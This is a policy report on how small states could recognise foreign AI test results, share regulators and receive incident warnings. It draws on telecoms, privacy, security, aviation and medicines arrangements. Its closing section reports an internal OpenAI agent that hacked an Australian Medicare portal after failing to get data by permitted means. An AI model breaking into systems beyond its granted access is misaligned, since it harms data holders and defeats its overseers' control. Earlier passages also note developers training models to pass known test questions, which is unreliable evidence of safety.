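ASEAN members first agreed to recognise each other's tests, and only in 2005 signed a second agreement to harmonise the requirements, the reverse of the order they followed for cosmetics. In the meantime, a Thai laboratory might have had to test the same iron against several sets of national rules. Recognition can therefore start before members agree on a common standard, but it saves less work without one. Some members applied the harmonised rules years late.

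All ten governments signed the agreement, but ASEAN does not seem to publish how many products enter one member country on the basis of a test done in another, so it is hard to know how much the agreement is used or how much time or money it has saved. A country without a listed laboratory can accept its neighbours' reports, but its own manufacturers have to send their products abroad for testing.

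### Privacy certificates

Routers are fairly simple to certify. Certification under APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), which date from 2011, is closer to certifying AI because the certifier has to judge how a company behaves. CIPL's *Global CBPR & Global PRP Systems Playbook* (2026), a guide from a privacy think tank partly funded by companies, explains the process. A company that sends personal data abroad answers a questionnaire about its policies. A certifier, known as an accountability agent, checks the answers against 50 requirements, helps the company fix any gaps and issues a certificate. The company must confirm every year that it still complies.

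The certifier may be a business, a non-profit or a public body. It also handles complaints, and must refer a company to the authorities if it reasonably believes that the company's failure to correct a problem could break the law. Yang, in *The Emerging Model for Harmonizing Cross-Border Data Transfer Laws*, calls this a "public-private gatekeeper model". Yang thinks it deserves more attention but says it is not yet clear whether it will succeed in practice.

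A public authority has to be able to enforce the certificate, but this does not always require a special law. In the United States, which has no general privacy law, certified companies must publicly promise to follow the rules, and the Federal Trade Commission can punish a false promise as deception. The same method could work for AI, because many countries without an AI law have a consumer protection law. A developer that advertised a certificate and then skipped the tests would be misleading its customers.

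The difficulty is that a foreign authority would usually have to enforce the certificate. A company can certify only where it is "primarily located", in practice where it has its headquarters. For most frontier developers that would be the United States or China, so a customer in Fiji would depend on an American or Chinese authority to act. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement* lets authorities ask one another for help, but giving it is voluntary.

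### Why few companies signed up

About a decade after APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system began, it had 48 certified companies, 39 of them in the United States, according to MLex's *CBPR regains its mojo as South Korean tech companies consider its benefits*. By March 2023 it had slightly more than 60, according to *Industry Perspective*, a paper for APEC's business advisory council (Latch, 2023). Nine of APEC's 21 economies had joined, and only five of those had appointed a certifier.

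In 2022 the participating economies set up the Global CBPR Forum to admit members from outside APEC. The Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026) says that its certificates started in June 2025 with about 100 companies, covering more than 2,000 corporate entities. Nine months later the number of companies had grown by 30 per cent, to about 130. Dubai's financial centre, which has its own data protection law, became the tenth member. Growth has picked up, but 130 companies is still very few for a system that began in 2011.

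Latch's survey and interviews suggest why. Three-quarters of respondents said they had no trouble moving personal data across borders, mostly because they used contracts instead. Only slightly more than half had heard of the CBPR, and awareness among firms in general may be lower, because the survey went to business networks, whose members probably know more about such schemes. A certificate did not release a company from any local law, small firms could not afford it, and some companies worried that the certifier would become another enforcer. One large company expected certification to take up to six months.

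An AI certificate could easily fail for the same reason, since developers already sell to most of the world without one. Companies need to gain something from being certified. Japan, Singapore, Bermuda and Dubai's financial centre now accept the CBPR certificate as a legal basis for sending data abroad, which makes it more useful to companies. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably a public tender that only suppliers with a recognised test report can win. A large supplier might get its system tested if eleven countries set this condition, even if a single ministry's tender would not interest it.

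### When joining requires an enforcer

The Forum's entry rules are a serious obstacle for the weakest states. The Global CBPR Forum's *Membership Application* requires a member to have a public authority that takes part in the enforcement arrangement. An associate, which has no say in decisions, still needs a law that protects personal information and a public body that can investigate or bring cases. Timor-Leste, which has no consolidated data protection law, might not qualify even as an associate.

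A concession for small jurisdictions lets a member recognise the certificates in its own law without appointing a certifier. Its companies can then send data to certified firms elsewhere, but cannot obtain certificates themselves. The member saves the cost of a certification body but still needs the enforcement authority.

This requirement makes sense for privacy because data travels in both directions, and Japan has good reason to care what happens to its citizens' records in another country. A certificate that nobody can enforce would also weaken all the others.

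The argument for requiring an enforcement authority is much weaker for a state that only buys tested AI systems. If a Singaporean laboratory tests a hospital chatbot and Timor-Leste accepts the report, Timor-Leste's lack of a regulator does not make the report less accurate or put patients in Singapore at risk. An AI arrangement could therefore require an enforcement authority only from members that issue reports or certificates, and ask the rest to name an office that can receive them. Buying states would still be safer with their own authority, because somebody has to act when a supplier ignores the terms, but lacking one is a poor reason to exclude them.

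### Members that only accept certificates

An arrangement for computer security already works this way. The Common Criteria are international standards for evaluating products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. A company states what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory checks the claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Some members of the arrangement both issue and accept certificates, while others, known as consuming participants, only accept them.

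Such consumers have joined steadily, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, including Ethiopia in 2017, Indonesia in 2019, Jordan in 2024 and Bangladesh in 2025. Cyprus became the 36th participant in July 2025 and gave the job to an existing office, its Digital Security Authority. The latest announced number of issuing members, from March 2023, is 18, so about half of the participants seem to be consumers.

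Common Criteria has a procedure for consumers to become issuers. Poland joined as a consumer in December 2018 and qualified to issue certificates just over four years later. A state could likewise join an AI arrangement as a consumer now and open a laboratory when it has the staff.

Some countries, however, have stopped issuing certificates, including Britain in 2019 and New Zealand in 2021. Britain said that demand was limited and that evaluating individual products was of "diminishing" relevance. It said that secure design, awareness of threats and a quick response to them also mattered. This is a warning for anyone who wants to build AI safety around certificates, since one of the world's best-equipped cybersecurity agencies decided that issuing them was not worth the staff. But Britain still accepts certificates issued by other members.

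Members also limit which of one another's certificates they recognise. Evaluations have seven levels, with deeper checks at the higher ones. Before a 2014 revision, members recognised certificates only up to the fourth level, as the consultancy Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions* reported. The revision lowered the general limit to the second level, with exceptions for products that follow a jointly agreed specification. Governments would probably be at least as cautious about AI tests that involve weapons or national security.

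Singapore's security labels for smart home devices are a simpler example. The scheme has four levels, and the higher ones require laboratory tests. Since 2021 Singapore has signed separate agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise one another's labels. Singapore treats Finland's single label as equal to its own third level, so two schemes do not need the same structure for mutual recognition to work. But each partner already had its own label, so this approach does not help a country without one, such as Laos.

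Laos could still mention Singapore's label in its tenders without asking anyone's permission, but it would have no formal right to be told when a label is withdrawn or to complain about a laboratory. It may not need these rights when buying a cheap camera, but it would need them for a system that helps to diagnose patients.

### Fifty-five agreements or eleven

Singapore's method requires many more agreements as the number of partners grows. If ASEAN's eleven members each signed a separate agreement with every other member, they would need 55 agreements (11 × 10 ÷ 2). If they all joined one arrangement, they would need only eleven accessions. A twelfth state would add eleven bilateral agreements, but only one accession.

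The five-person digital unit imagined earlier had 200 working days a year for AI. If a bilateral agreement took 20 days to negotiate, ten of them would use up the whole year. Joining one arrangement might take 40 days, because the text is longer and more people have to approve it. (Both figures are invented.)

For AI, not all 55 pairs would need an agreement, because states without a laboratory worth recognising need none with one another. If only Singapore had such a laboratory, the other ten would each need an agreement with Singapore, for a total of ten. With two such laboratories the total would be 19. The single text also has to be written first, and under consensus one government can hold it up for years. A small group could reasonably start with a few identically worded bilateral agreements and merge them later.

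Under a single arrangement, members still have to check laboratories, but they can share the work by sending one inspection team on behalf of all eleven. If nobody sends a team, each member is trusting the other ten governments to be honest about their own institutions.

### Trying every laboratory

A state that joins a recognition arrangement benefits from the good laboratories in it, but also has to accept certificates from the bad ones. Suppose an arrangement has eleven members, each with one laboratory that wrongly passes an unsafe AI system 5 per cent of the time. A developer with an unsafe system may try all eleven laboratories, and a pass from any one of them lets it sell in all eleven markets.

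Suppose eleven laboratories recognise each other's results, and each catches an unsafe system 95 per cent of the time. If all eleven test the system and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they all catch it is 0.95¹¹, or about 57 per cent. That leaves a chance of about 43 per cent that at least one laboratory wrongly passes the system and the others accept the result, which is more than eight times the 5 per cent chance of a wrong pass from a single laboratory.

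Members can bring the figure down by changing the rules on who chooses the laboratory and how many passes a product needs.

| Rule | Chance that the unsafe system is accepted |
|---|---|
| The developer may try all 11 laboratories and needs one pass | 43% |
| The developer may try all 11 and needs two passes | 10% |
| The developer may try three and needs one pass | 14% |
| The arrangement picks one laboratory by lot, and its result is final | 5% |
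| The arrangement picks two by lot, and both must pass the system | 0.25% |

Picking by lot works better than adding more tests that the developer chooses. However, two laboratories cost more than one and will reject more safe systems by mistake.

In practice, some laboratories would be worse than others. If ten of them passed 5 per cent of unsafe systems and the eleventh passed half, a developer that tried all eleven would have a 70 per cent chance of getting an unsafe system approved, compared with 43 per cent if all eleven passed 5 per cent. Developers would soon learn which laboratory to visit, especially if they paid its fees. Checking the weakest laboratory is therefore more useful than improving the best one, and members need to be able to suspend it in less than the six months the telecoms procedure can take.

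The laboratories' mistakes would not be fully independent either. If all eleven used the same questions, and those questions missed the danger, the laboratories would tend to be wrong together. If they always made the same mistakes, trying ten more laboratories would not help the developer, but a second laboratory would add no protection, and every figure in the table would be 5 per cent. Laboratories that share a test should each add some private questions.

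The existing arrangements offer only partial protection. The CBPR's headquarters rule stops a company from choosing the most lenient country, but an American company can still choose among the five certifiers listed in the Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agents*. At the same invented error rate, the chance that at least one of five certifiers would give a wrong pass is about 23 per cent. The Forum requires its certifiers to avoid conflicts of interest, but most still compete for customers. The telecoms arrangement requires certifiers to publish a list of the equipment they approve, but has no rule about publishing what they reject.

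An AI arrangement should have a register of every attempt to pass a test. The developer would list the system in the register before testing starts, and the laboratory would record the result, pass or fail. A buyer could then see, for example, that a system with one pass had also failed ten times. Developers will object that this exposes trade secrets, but the register would need only the product's name, the version, the test and the result.

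### Why an AI certificate is harder to trust

A certified router leaves the factory much like the one the laboratory tested, but a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers can change overnight under the same name. The company may retrain the model, alter its hidden instructions or loosen a filter, and a hospital using the chatbot might not notice. Common Criteria certificates are valid for five years, far longer than most AI models stay in use. The scheme's members published their first guidance on evaluating cloud products only in February 2024, which suggests that security evaluators have also found it difficult to assess services that keep changing.

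Under the CBPR, if a certified company makes a material change to its privacy policy, the certifier must review the company immediately. Similarly, an AI certificate could name the exact version of the model and lapse when the supplier changes it, unless the new version passes a short repeat test. A ministry could also write into its contract that the supplier may not change the model without notice. A downloaded model stays the same until somebody changes it, but anyone with modest skills can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the certificate does not cover the altered copy.

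Language differences make it difficult to use a test result from one country in another. Dias cites estimates of 1,500 to 3,000 languages in Africa and about 1,200 in Southeast Asia. Measures of toxic language from Western countries can miss the coded words that people elsewhere use in hate speech. Tools for detecting AI-generated images have also struggled with the poor-quality files that people in many countries share. Countries also have different priorities. Southeast Asian governments worry especially about scams, while Pacific islands are more concerned with the environment and with control over indigenous languages and data.

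The telecoms arrangement suggests an answer, because its laboratories test to the importing country's rules. Cambodia could ask for tests in Khmer without having its own laboratory. Its officials, with a few doctors and translators, could write questions that a patient might really ask, and a Singaporean laboratory could put them to the chatbot. This would be a valuable contribution to the arrangement, because the laboratory could not easily write the questions itself. Some of them would have to stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to answer those questions and little else.

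A certificate should name the use as well as the model, because a model that summarises medical articles accurately may be dangerous if a nurse asks it for a child's dose. An electrical certificate may likewise cover a lamp for indoor use only.

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a pass, since there are few agreed limits for dangerous AI capabilities and developers mostly set their own. For some harms, a forum could choose a number, such as letting a public chatbot comply with no more than 1 per cent of requests to write a scam message. This limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as many speed limits are. But 1 per cent would be far too high for requests to help make a biological weapon, because somebody can ask a hundred times and a single good answer may be enough.

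The result also depends on the testers' effort and resources. A team with a month, good software tools and a biologist will uncover more of a model's capabilities than two people with an afternoon and a list of questions. Two laboratories can therefore honestly report opposite results for the same model, and a certificate marked only "pass" doesn't show why they differ.

### Starting with test reports

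For these reasons, AI tests are much better suited to something like the telecoms arrangement's Phase I than to Phase II. A test report can give the model's version, the date, the languages, the time spent testing and the share of harmful requests that the model answered. A certificate would require governments to agree on a pass mark first, but with a test report each government can decide whether the result is good enough for its own hospitals, and two governments can disagree without leaving the arrangement.

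The Common Criteria is the best model for membership because it lets a state accept results before it can produce any. In an AI version, the states that only accept results would also need to supply test questions in their own languages and report failures after a system goes into use, which their Common Criteria counterparts do not usually do. This would give them some influence over what the laboratories look for. It would also cost little compared with running a laboratory, though good questions take work to write and check.

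Proposals for AI have so far been more general. Cai and Guan recommend mutual recognition of regional testing tools and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Testing tools are fairly easy to recognise, since two laboratories can run the same software and compare results. Sandboxes are riskier to recognise, because a lending system that worked well for six months under close supervision in Singapore may do badly in Laos, where the borrowers would be different and nobody would be supervising it. Governments could safely share the evidence from a sandbox, but they should not treat another country's permission as their own.

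Cai and Guan also argue that developing countries need the ability to evaluate models more than they need representation in international forums. A recognition arrangement could discourage them from building that ability, because a ministry that can always accept Singapore's report has less reason to train its own testers. Issuing members could reduce this risk by including one or two officials from states that rely on their reports in each round of tests. The telecoms arrangement already lists staff exchanges and joint audits as ways to build confidence.

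The EU's AI Act could give certifiers outside the EU access to a much larger market. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment, including AI in many medical devices and certain biometric systems. The Act allows certifiers from a non-EU country to do this work if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. An ASEAN or African laboratory that qualified would have paying customers, which would help it stay open. The process covers particular uses of AI rather than frontier models in general.

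No comparable arrangement exists for the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models. The British and American institutes test for some of these capabilities, but they do not issue certificates, so other states have nothing formal to recognise.

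## Sharing a regulator or relying on another country's

When there is no certificate to recognise, a government still needs someone to judge whether an AI system is safe enough to use. If its own staff cannot do this, it can pool staff with other states in a regional body or rely on a foreign authority's assessment. Small states already do both in telecoms, aviation and medicines.

Even rich countries may need to share a regulator or rely on another country's if they are small. *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* (Preston, Freitas Dias and colleagues, 2020) compared medicines regulation in 35 countries of the Americas. Countries with smaller populations and smaller total economies tended to have less regulatory capacity, but capacity did not follow income per person, and many of the weaker systems were in fairly rich countries. This is probably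 because regulation takes a certain number of people, and a small health ministry may employ only a handful. The problem will probably be worse for AI, because AI evaluators are scarcer than pharmacists.

In all four arrangements below, national governments remain legally responsible, whoever does the technical work.

| Body | Who does the technical work | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
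| ECTEL (telecoms, Eastern Caribbean) | Its own staff in Saint Lucia | Ministers in five states, with advice from national commissions | Companies, through fees; members cover any deficit |
| PASO (aviation, Pacific) | Visiting inspectors | National aviation authorities | Members and donors |
| Caribbean Regulatory System (medicines) | Three staff in Trinidad, using foreign approvals | Health ministries or national medicines authorities | Mainly donors, plus small fees |
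| ZaZiBoNa (medicines, southern Africa) | Assessors from nine national authorities | Each national authority | Manufacturers, through fees to each country |

### A telecoms authority for five states

The Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) serves Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. It was the world's first multi-country telecoms regulator, according to *ECTEL's Story Must Be Known* (The Voice, 2022). The five states signed its founding treaty in 2000. The current text is in *Treaty Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority* (Saint Lucia Attorney General's Chambers, 2023).

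Suppose a company wants to run a mobile network in Grenada. ECTEL's staff check whether it meets the technical and financial requirements and make a recommendation. Grenada's own telecoms commission processes the application and advises the minister, who awards the licence. If the company later breaks the terms, ECTEL can recommend that Grenada suspend or revoke the licence, but cannot do either itself.

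Fees from companies pay for ECTEL. If the fees fall short, the five governments must make up the difference within 60 days of a request, and a state that owes more than one annual payment can lose its vote. According to ECTEL's *Annual Report 2016* (2018), the authority collected EC$11.3 million (US$4.2 million) in the year to September 2016, about 1.4 per cent of the sector's revenue. It had roughly two dozen posts and recommended 58 frequency authorisations, but complained that it had too few staff and inadequate tools.

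This method has kept ECTEL free of donors, but its *Consultation Paper on the Review of Annual Spectrum Fees* (2026) says that fees have not kept pace with costs. The paper keeps the figures confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap is. In the year to September 2015, ECTEL paid EC$8.8 million of surplus back to its members. By August 2026 it was proposing to raise several fees, because nobody had reviewed the whole schedule since 2006 and prices in Saint Lucia had since risen by more than 37 per cent. Some companies also pay late. St Vincent's telecoms commission, the NTRC, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that about a sixth of the frequency fees it collected in 2025 had been due the year before.

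ECTEL has not replaced the national regulators. St Vincent's commission has 15 staff, including an intern, for a population of about 100,000, and it lists insufficient funding from ECTEL among the threats to its work. A state that joined a regional AI office would still need a few people at home to make decisions and deal with suppliers.

ECTEL's ministers can decide by majority, but each country has to pass its own laws. This was fairly quick for small changes. ECTEL adopted rules on service quality in 2007, and four of the five states had put them into national law by 2009, according to Digital Regulation Platform's *The ECTEL experience of quality of service regulation*. A new communications bill has taken much longer, 13 years by 2022, The Voice reported. St Kitts and Nevis passed it in February 2021 and St Vincent in October 2022, according to Digital Watch's *Electronic Communications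 Bill*, but ECTEL's *General Agenda* (2025) shows that it was still before the board in September 2025. Even in St Vincent, the commission's report for 2025 describes the framework still in effect as outdated. An AI office should therefore start with powers that ministries already have.

ECTEL could perhaps take on AI. In February 2026 the chair of its ministerial council said that rapid advances in AI made ECTEL "critically placed" to protect consumers, according to Nevis Pages' *Council of Ministers Reaffirms ECTEL's Role in Safeguarding Consumers Amid Emerging Technologies* (2026). The treaty does not cover content services, so most chatbots probably fall outside ECTEL's present work, and all five states would have to accept any amendment. But the treaty also lets the council assign ECTEL other functions by resolution, which may be enough for an advisory role.

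### Sharing aviation inspectors

Aviation safety and AI testing are both short of experienced people who can find the faults in somebody else's system. Every state is responsible for the safety of its own airlines, however small. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), founded in 2005 and based in Vanuatu, sends inspectors to ten island states so that each doesn't have to employ a full team.

PASO completed 519 audit days for its members in 2019, 239 in 2020 during the pandemic, and 683 in 2021, according to Scoop's *Positive Outlook Forecast For Pacific Aviation Safety And Security Services*. For 2024 PASO reported 568 days of oversight, which may not be quite the same measure. At 200 working days a year, the 2021 total would take three to four inspectors, or about a third of an inspector for each member. The best argument for pooling is that a government with too little work for a full-time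 inspector can share one.

Inspectors from the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) advise national authorities, which decide whether an airline may fly. In 2026, about two decades after PASO was founded, ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, proposed sending an expert to help it prepare for oversight duties that members would formally delegate to it. Six Eastern Caribbean states have gone further and share a single civil aviation authority, which licenses pilots and certifies airlines for all of them. A separate CARICOM body, the Caribbean Aviation Safety and Security Oversight System, helps a wider group of member states borrow one another's inspectors.

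PASO depends on donors as well as its members. The World Bank approved a further US$3.5 million in 2018, according to Corporate Travel Community's *World Bank approves additional funding for Pacific Aviation Safety Office* (2018). Corporate Travel Community's *PASO announces New Zealand Govt funding support* (2021) reported that New Zealand had promised NZ$9.1 million over five years. That is about NZ$180,000 a year for each member. The agreement was signed in September 2021, so it was due to end in 2026. In November 2025, PASO (2025) was still thanking Australia, New Zealand and the World Bank for their support.

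PASO started poorly despite outside funding. The Asian Development Bank (ADB) helped to set it up, and ADB's own review, *Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)*, called the early management weak and noted that some members wanted clearer accounts. PASO also had to bring in experienced staff from richer countries, and ADB expected local expertise to take many years to develop. Members have since used PASO more, which the World Bank (2018) took as a sign of confidence, though the World Bank was also one of PASO's funders. A regional AI office should expect to recruit its first evaluators from abroad and should pair them with local staff from the beginning.

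### Relying on another country's approval of a medicine

The Caribbean Regulatory System, run by CARICOM's public health agency, pools regulatory work across countries and relies on approvals made elsewhere. Health ministers agreed to it in 2014, and it began reviewing medicines in 2017. A manufacturer can apply only if one of ten reference authorities has already approved the product. They are the US, EU and Canadian regulators, six in Latin America, and the World Health Organization's (WHO) prequalification programme.

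The staff check that the medicine is exactly the one the reference authority approved, including its formula and factory. They also read selected documents, such as data on whether it keeps in a hot, humid climate, but they do not repeat the original assessment. If satisfied, they recommend the medicine to the member states, which are expected to accept or refuse it within 60 days.

*An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020) found that the median time from application to recommendation was 57.5 days for the ten products approved in 2017 and 148 days for the eleven approved in 2018. The process slowed largely because the only full-time post was vacant from December 2017 until March 2018. Applications had also become harder to verify. By the second half of 2018, waiting and assessment times had returned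 to their 2017 levels.

Extavour worked for the system, so the study's conclusion that it is "effective and efficient" is not independent, but the dates are easy to check. There is no comparable figure from before 2017, and Preston and colleagues say only that assessments in most Caribbean countries normally took years.

By June 2025 the system had recommended 353 products and had a staff of three, according to The Voice's *CARPHA Strengthens Medicine and Vaccine Oversight Across the Caribbean* (2025). Uptake was less impressive. Guyana had registered 164 of the products, but the article's other two examples, Haiti and the Bahamas, had registered five and two. A recommendation achieves little if the ministry has no procedure for acting on it, and Devex's *Better together* reported that only about a quarter of the health agency's members had procedures for authorising medicines. Extavour,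 who manages the system, admitted in DIA Global Forum's *Healthy People, Healthy Spaces, Healthy Caribbean* (2023) that some countries lacked the necessary laws and others were slow to decide.

The system has value beyond registrations. During the pandemic, its staff summarised the evidence on COVID-19 vaccines and passed on later changes, such as a longer shelf life, so that countries did not throw away usable doses. The Bahamas used this advice to choose among vaccines from different donors and suppliers. Members can still build their own capacity while using the shared service. Barbados, for example, is setting up a national medicines authority, according to PAHO's *Barbados makes progress towards a National Regulatory Authority* (2026).

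The system was free to use until November 2019, when it introduced fees of US$300 for manufacturers and US$150 for local importers. Even a US$300 fee on all 353 products would have raised only about US$106,000 over eight years, which would not pay three professionals for long. In 2023 the system still depended on the Gates Foundation and the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO's office for the Americas.

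The Caribbean staff also had trouble getting evidence. Large regulators have little reason to sign confidentiality agreements with very small ones, so the staff had to verify many products from public sources. Under a later agreement, PAHO began to share non-public files on medicines it recommends for purchase (PAHO, 2021).

### Joint reviews in southern Africa

In southern Africa, national regulators share the work of assessing medicines. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started the arrangement, called ZaZiBoNa, in 2013. Regulators in the region had long backlogs and trouble keeping staff, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*. All 16 members of the Southern African Development Community have since joined, but *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* counts only nine as active,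 because an active member must be able to assess medicines and inspect factories.

A manufacturer applies to at least two countries and pays each country's fee. Staff from one country write an assessment, staff from another review it, and assessors from all the active members then discuss it. Each country makes its own decision. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* reports that the group had assessed 333 applications by December 2021, with a median of 12 months to a recommendation. Some members took much longer under their national procedures.

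*Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe* found that the joint route produced only 11 per cent of registrations in that founding country in 2017 and 2019, and 4 per cent in 2018. National procedures also use up some of the time that joint review saves. According to *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines*, South Africa aims to complete the final authorisation step in 14 days, while Mozambique took more than 180. ZaZiBoNa has no legal authority to make countries act at the same time, and *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices* reports that they send a company questions about the same product at different times.

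The African Medicines Agency is meant to coordinate such work across the continent. African Union members adopted its treaty in February 2019, and it entered into force in November 2021, a much shorter wait than for the Malabo Convention. The agency, based in Kigali, appointed its first director-general only in 2025. It can organise joint assessments and give scientific advice, but national authorities will still decide which medicines to allow. It is too new for its record to be compared with ZaZiBoNa's.

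### A regional AI office

ZaZiBoNa works because several of its members can already assess medicines. Ten states with no AI evaluators would do better to copy the Caribbean system. A supplier that wanted to sell an AI system to their governments would send a regional office one file containing the system's version, intended use, test reports, known failures and any foreign approval. The office would check the file and recommend for or against the system. Each ministry would have 60 days to decide and could refuse for its own reasons. The office would publish the decisions and list the ministries that had not replied, because slow national decisions weakened both medicines schemes.

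If a chatbot recommended by the office gave a nurse the wrong dose, the health ministry would be responsible for choosing to use it, and the founding agreement should say so. The office would be responsible for the quality of its own advice.

The figures below are invented. The office has six staff, each with 200 working days a year, for a total of 1,200.

| Task | How the days add up | Days |
|---|---|---|
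| Suppliers' files | 30 systems at 10 days | 300 |
| Changes to recommended systems | 30 updates at 4 days | 120 |
| Advice on frontier models | 4 models at 10 days | 40 |
| Tests in local languages | 4 models at 25 days | 100 |
| Incident desk | 30 reports at 1 day, plus 5 serious cases at 10 days | 80 |
| Help for ministries | 10 states at 12 days | 120 |
| Management, recruitment and meetings | | 240 |
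| Total | | 1,000 |

The remaining 200 days equal one person's working year, so the office could in theory lose one person and still finish its work. The Caribbean medicines system had no such margin in 2018. But spare days help only if a colleague can do the missing person's job, so the office needs at least two evaluators and two people who can run the incident desk.

The office would take over the incident reports, the reports on frontier models and the language tests from the five-person digital unit imagined earlier. Together, these took 30 of the unit's 200 days of AI work. The unit would instead need 10 days to decide on five recommendations and 12 days for meetings, so it would save only eight days, but it would get much better advice.

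| Spending | US$ | Income | US$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of office | 120,000 | Three larger states at 80,000 | 240,000 |
| Two AI evaluators at 110,000 | 220,000 | Seven smaller states at 40,000 | 280,000 |
| Two incident and contract officers at 70,000 | 140,000 | Fees for 30 files at 4,000 | 120,000 |
| Administrator | 40,000 | Donor grant | 160,000 |
| Computing, translators, travel and rent | 280,000 | | |
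| Total | 800,000 | Total | 800,000 |

The members' contributions cover all the salaries, so the office could keep its staff if the donor left. If one of the larger states also stopped paying, income would fall to US$560,000, leaving only US$40,000 after salaries. The office should therefore build a reserve before it returns any surplus, and raise its fees with inflation. It could suspend the votes of members in arrears, as ECTEL can, but should keep sending them incident warnings.

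Thirty paying suppliers a year may be optimistic. The Caribbean medicines system received just over 100 applications in nearly three years when it charged nothing, according to Stabroek News' *Caribbean Public Health Agency sets fee for medicines recommendation* (2019). St Vincent's telecoms commission has suggested that large platforms such as WhatsApp, Netflix and Google pay into a regional data protection fund. A similar fund for AI would spare governments the contributions, but small states might struggle to collect the money, and an office funded by developers could be reluctant to criticise them. Ordinary supplier fees create a milder conflict of interest, so suppliers should pay before the review and get no refund if they fail.

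The office would cost less to run if it sat inside an existing organisation, as the medicines system does. ASEAN members could use the planned safety network secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. Governments still create new shared regulators when they have a strong enough reason. Five Caribbean states that sell citizenship to investors appointed a commission to set up a joint regulator for those programmes, according to ECCB's *Interim Regulatory Commission Publishes Draft Legislation*.

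### Where AI differs from medicines

The Caribbean procedure would be easiest to apply to AI that a foreign authority has already approved for a particular use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. The regional office could confirm that a supplier is offering the version the FDA authorised, read the test data and ask whether the device works with the scanners that local hospitals own.

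No authority approves frontier models as safe the way regulators approve medicines. China comes closest, because companies must register public generative AI services there before launch, but the checks are largely about content. AI safety institutes issue no certificates, so the office would have test results but no approval to rely on. A pharmacist can check in a few weeks whether a medicine is the one a reference authority approved, but judging whether a frontier model is safe enough is far harder, and two evaluators could not do it. For these models the office should summarise what others have tested, point out what nobody has tested, and advise ministries on particular uses. It might say that a model is good enough to draft letters but should not advise patients.

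Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a different problem because no company has to apply, pay a fee or report changes. The office could treat whoever puts the model into service as the applicant, much as the medicines system accepts applications from local importers. A contractor that built a benefits chatbot on a downloaded model, for example, would submit the application. But nobody can intercept a model that thousands of people have already copied the way a customs officer can hold a box of tablets at the port. The approach would also miss criminals who want the model to write malware, since they will not apply.

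The incident desk would help more against this kind of misuse than the recommendations would. Extavour describes how a company used the Caribbean reporting system to report a fake version of its COVID-19 medicine in one member state. The system's staff put the company in touch with the national regulator, and the authorities began to clamp down on unauthorised imports. An AI desk could pass on warnings in much the same way, but it could not recall the model.

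## Obtaining test results and incident warnings from host states

A regional incident desk must rely on a few sources for warnings about frontier models, because developers, AI safety institutes and the governments of host states hold most of the evidence. The harm can occur in any country with an internet connection, including one where nobody has bought the model.

### Who holds the evidence

Developers know the most because they test models before release and keep records of what their agents do, but the reports that some of them file under the Hiroshima Process need not include any test results. Host governments see some of what these reports leave out. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing how well advanced American models can hack. Outsiders know little about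 the framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government declined to give key documents to an American non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

The US government also decides which NATO allies can use the models that are best at hacking, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. If military allies have to wait for access, Dominica is unlikely to get it early.

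When a developer notices a problem with one of these models, it usually first tells the authorities in its own country, the victim or both. The host government may then brief close allies, often in secret. Everyone else tends to find out later, from a public statement.

The legal duties mostly cover the first step of this route, in which developers report to the host authorities. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. From January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice report to the AI Office in Brussels. None of these rules entitles a country such as Fiji to a copy of the reports.

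A state without an AI regulator can miss an incident warning at any stage. The developer may not know whom to write to there, and the host government may have no agreement to share secrets with that state. A later public statement may be too vague for a small ministry to act on.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

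Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review of billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
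| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute all know | 92 |

About nine-tenths of the delay passed before Australia received anything. A better contact point could have saved nine days at most. A deadline for OpenAI could have saved about four weeks, the time between its internal record and its email. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had apparently not yet noticed what its agent had done.

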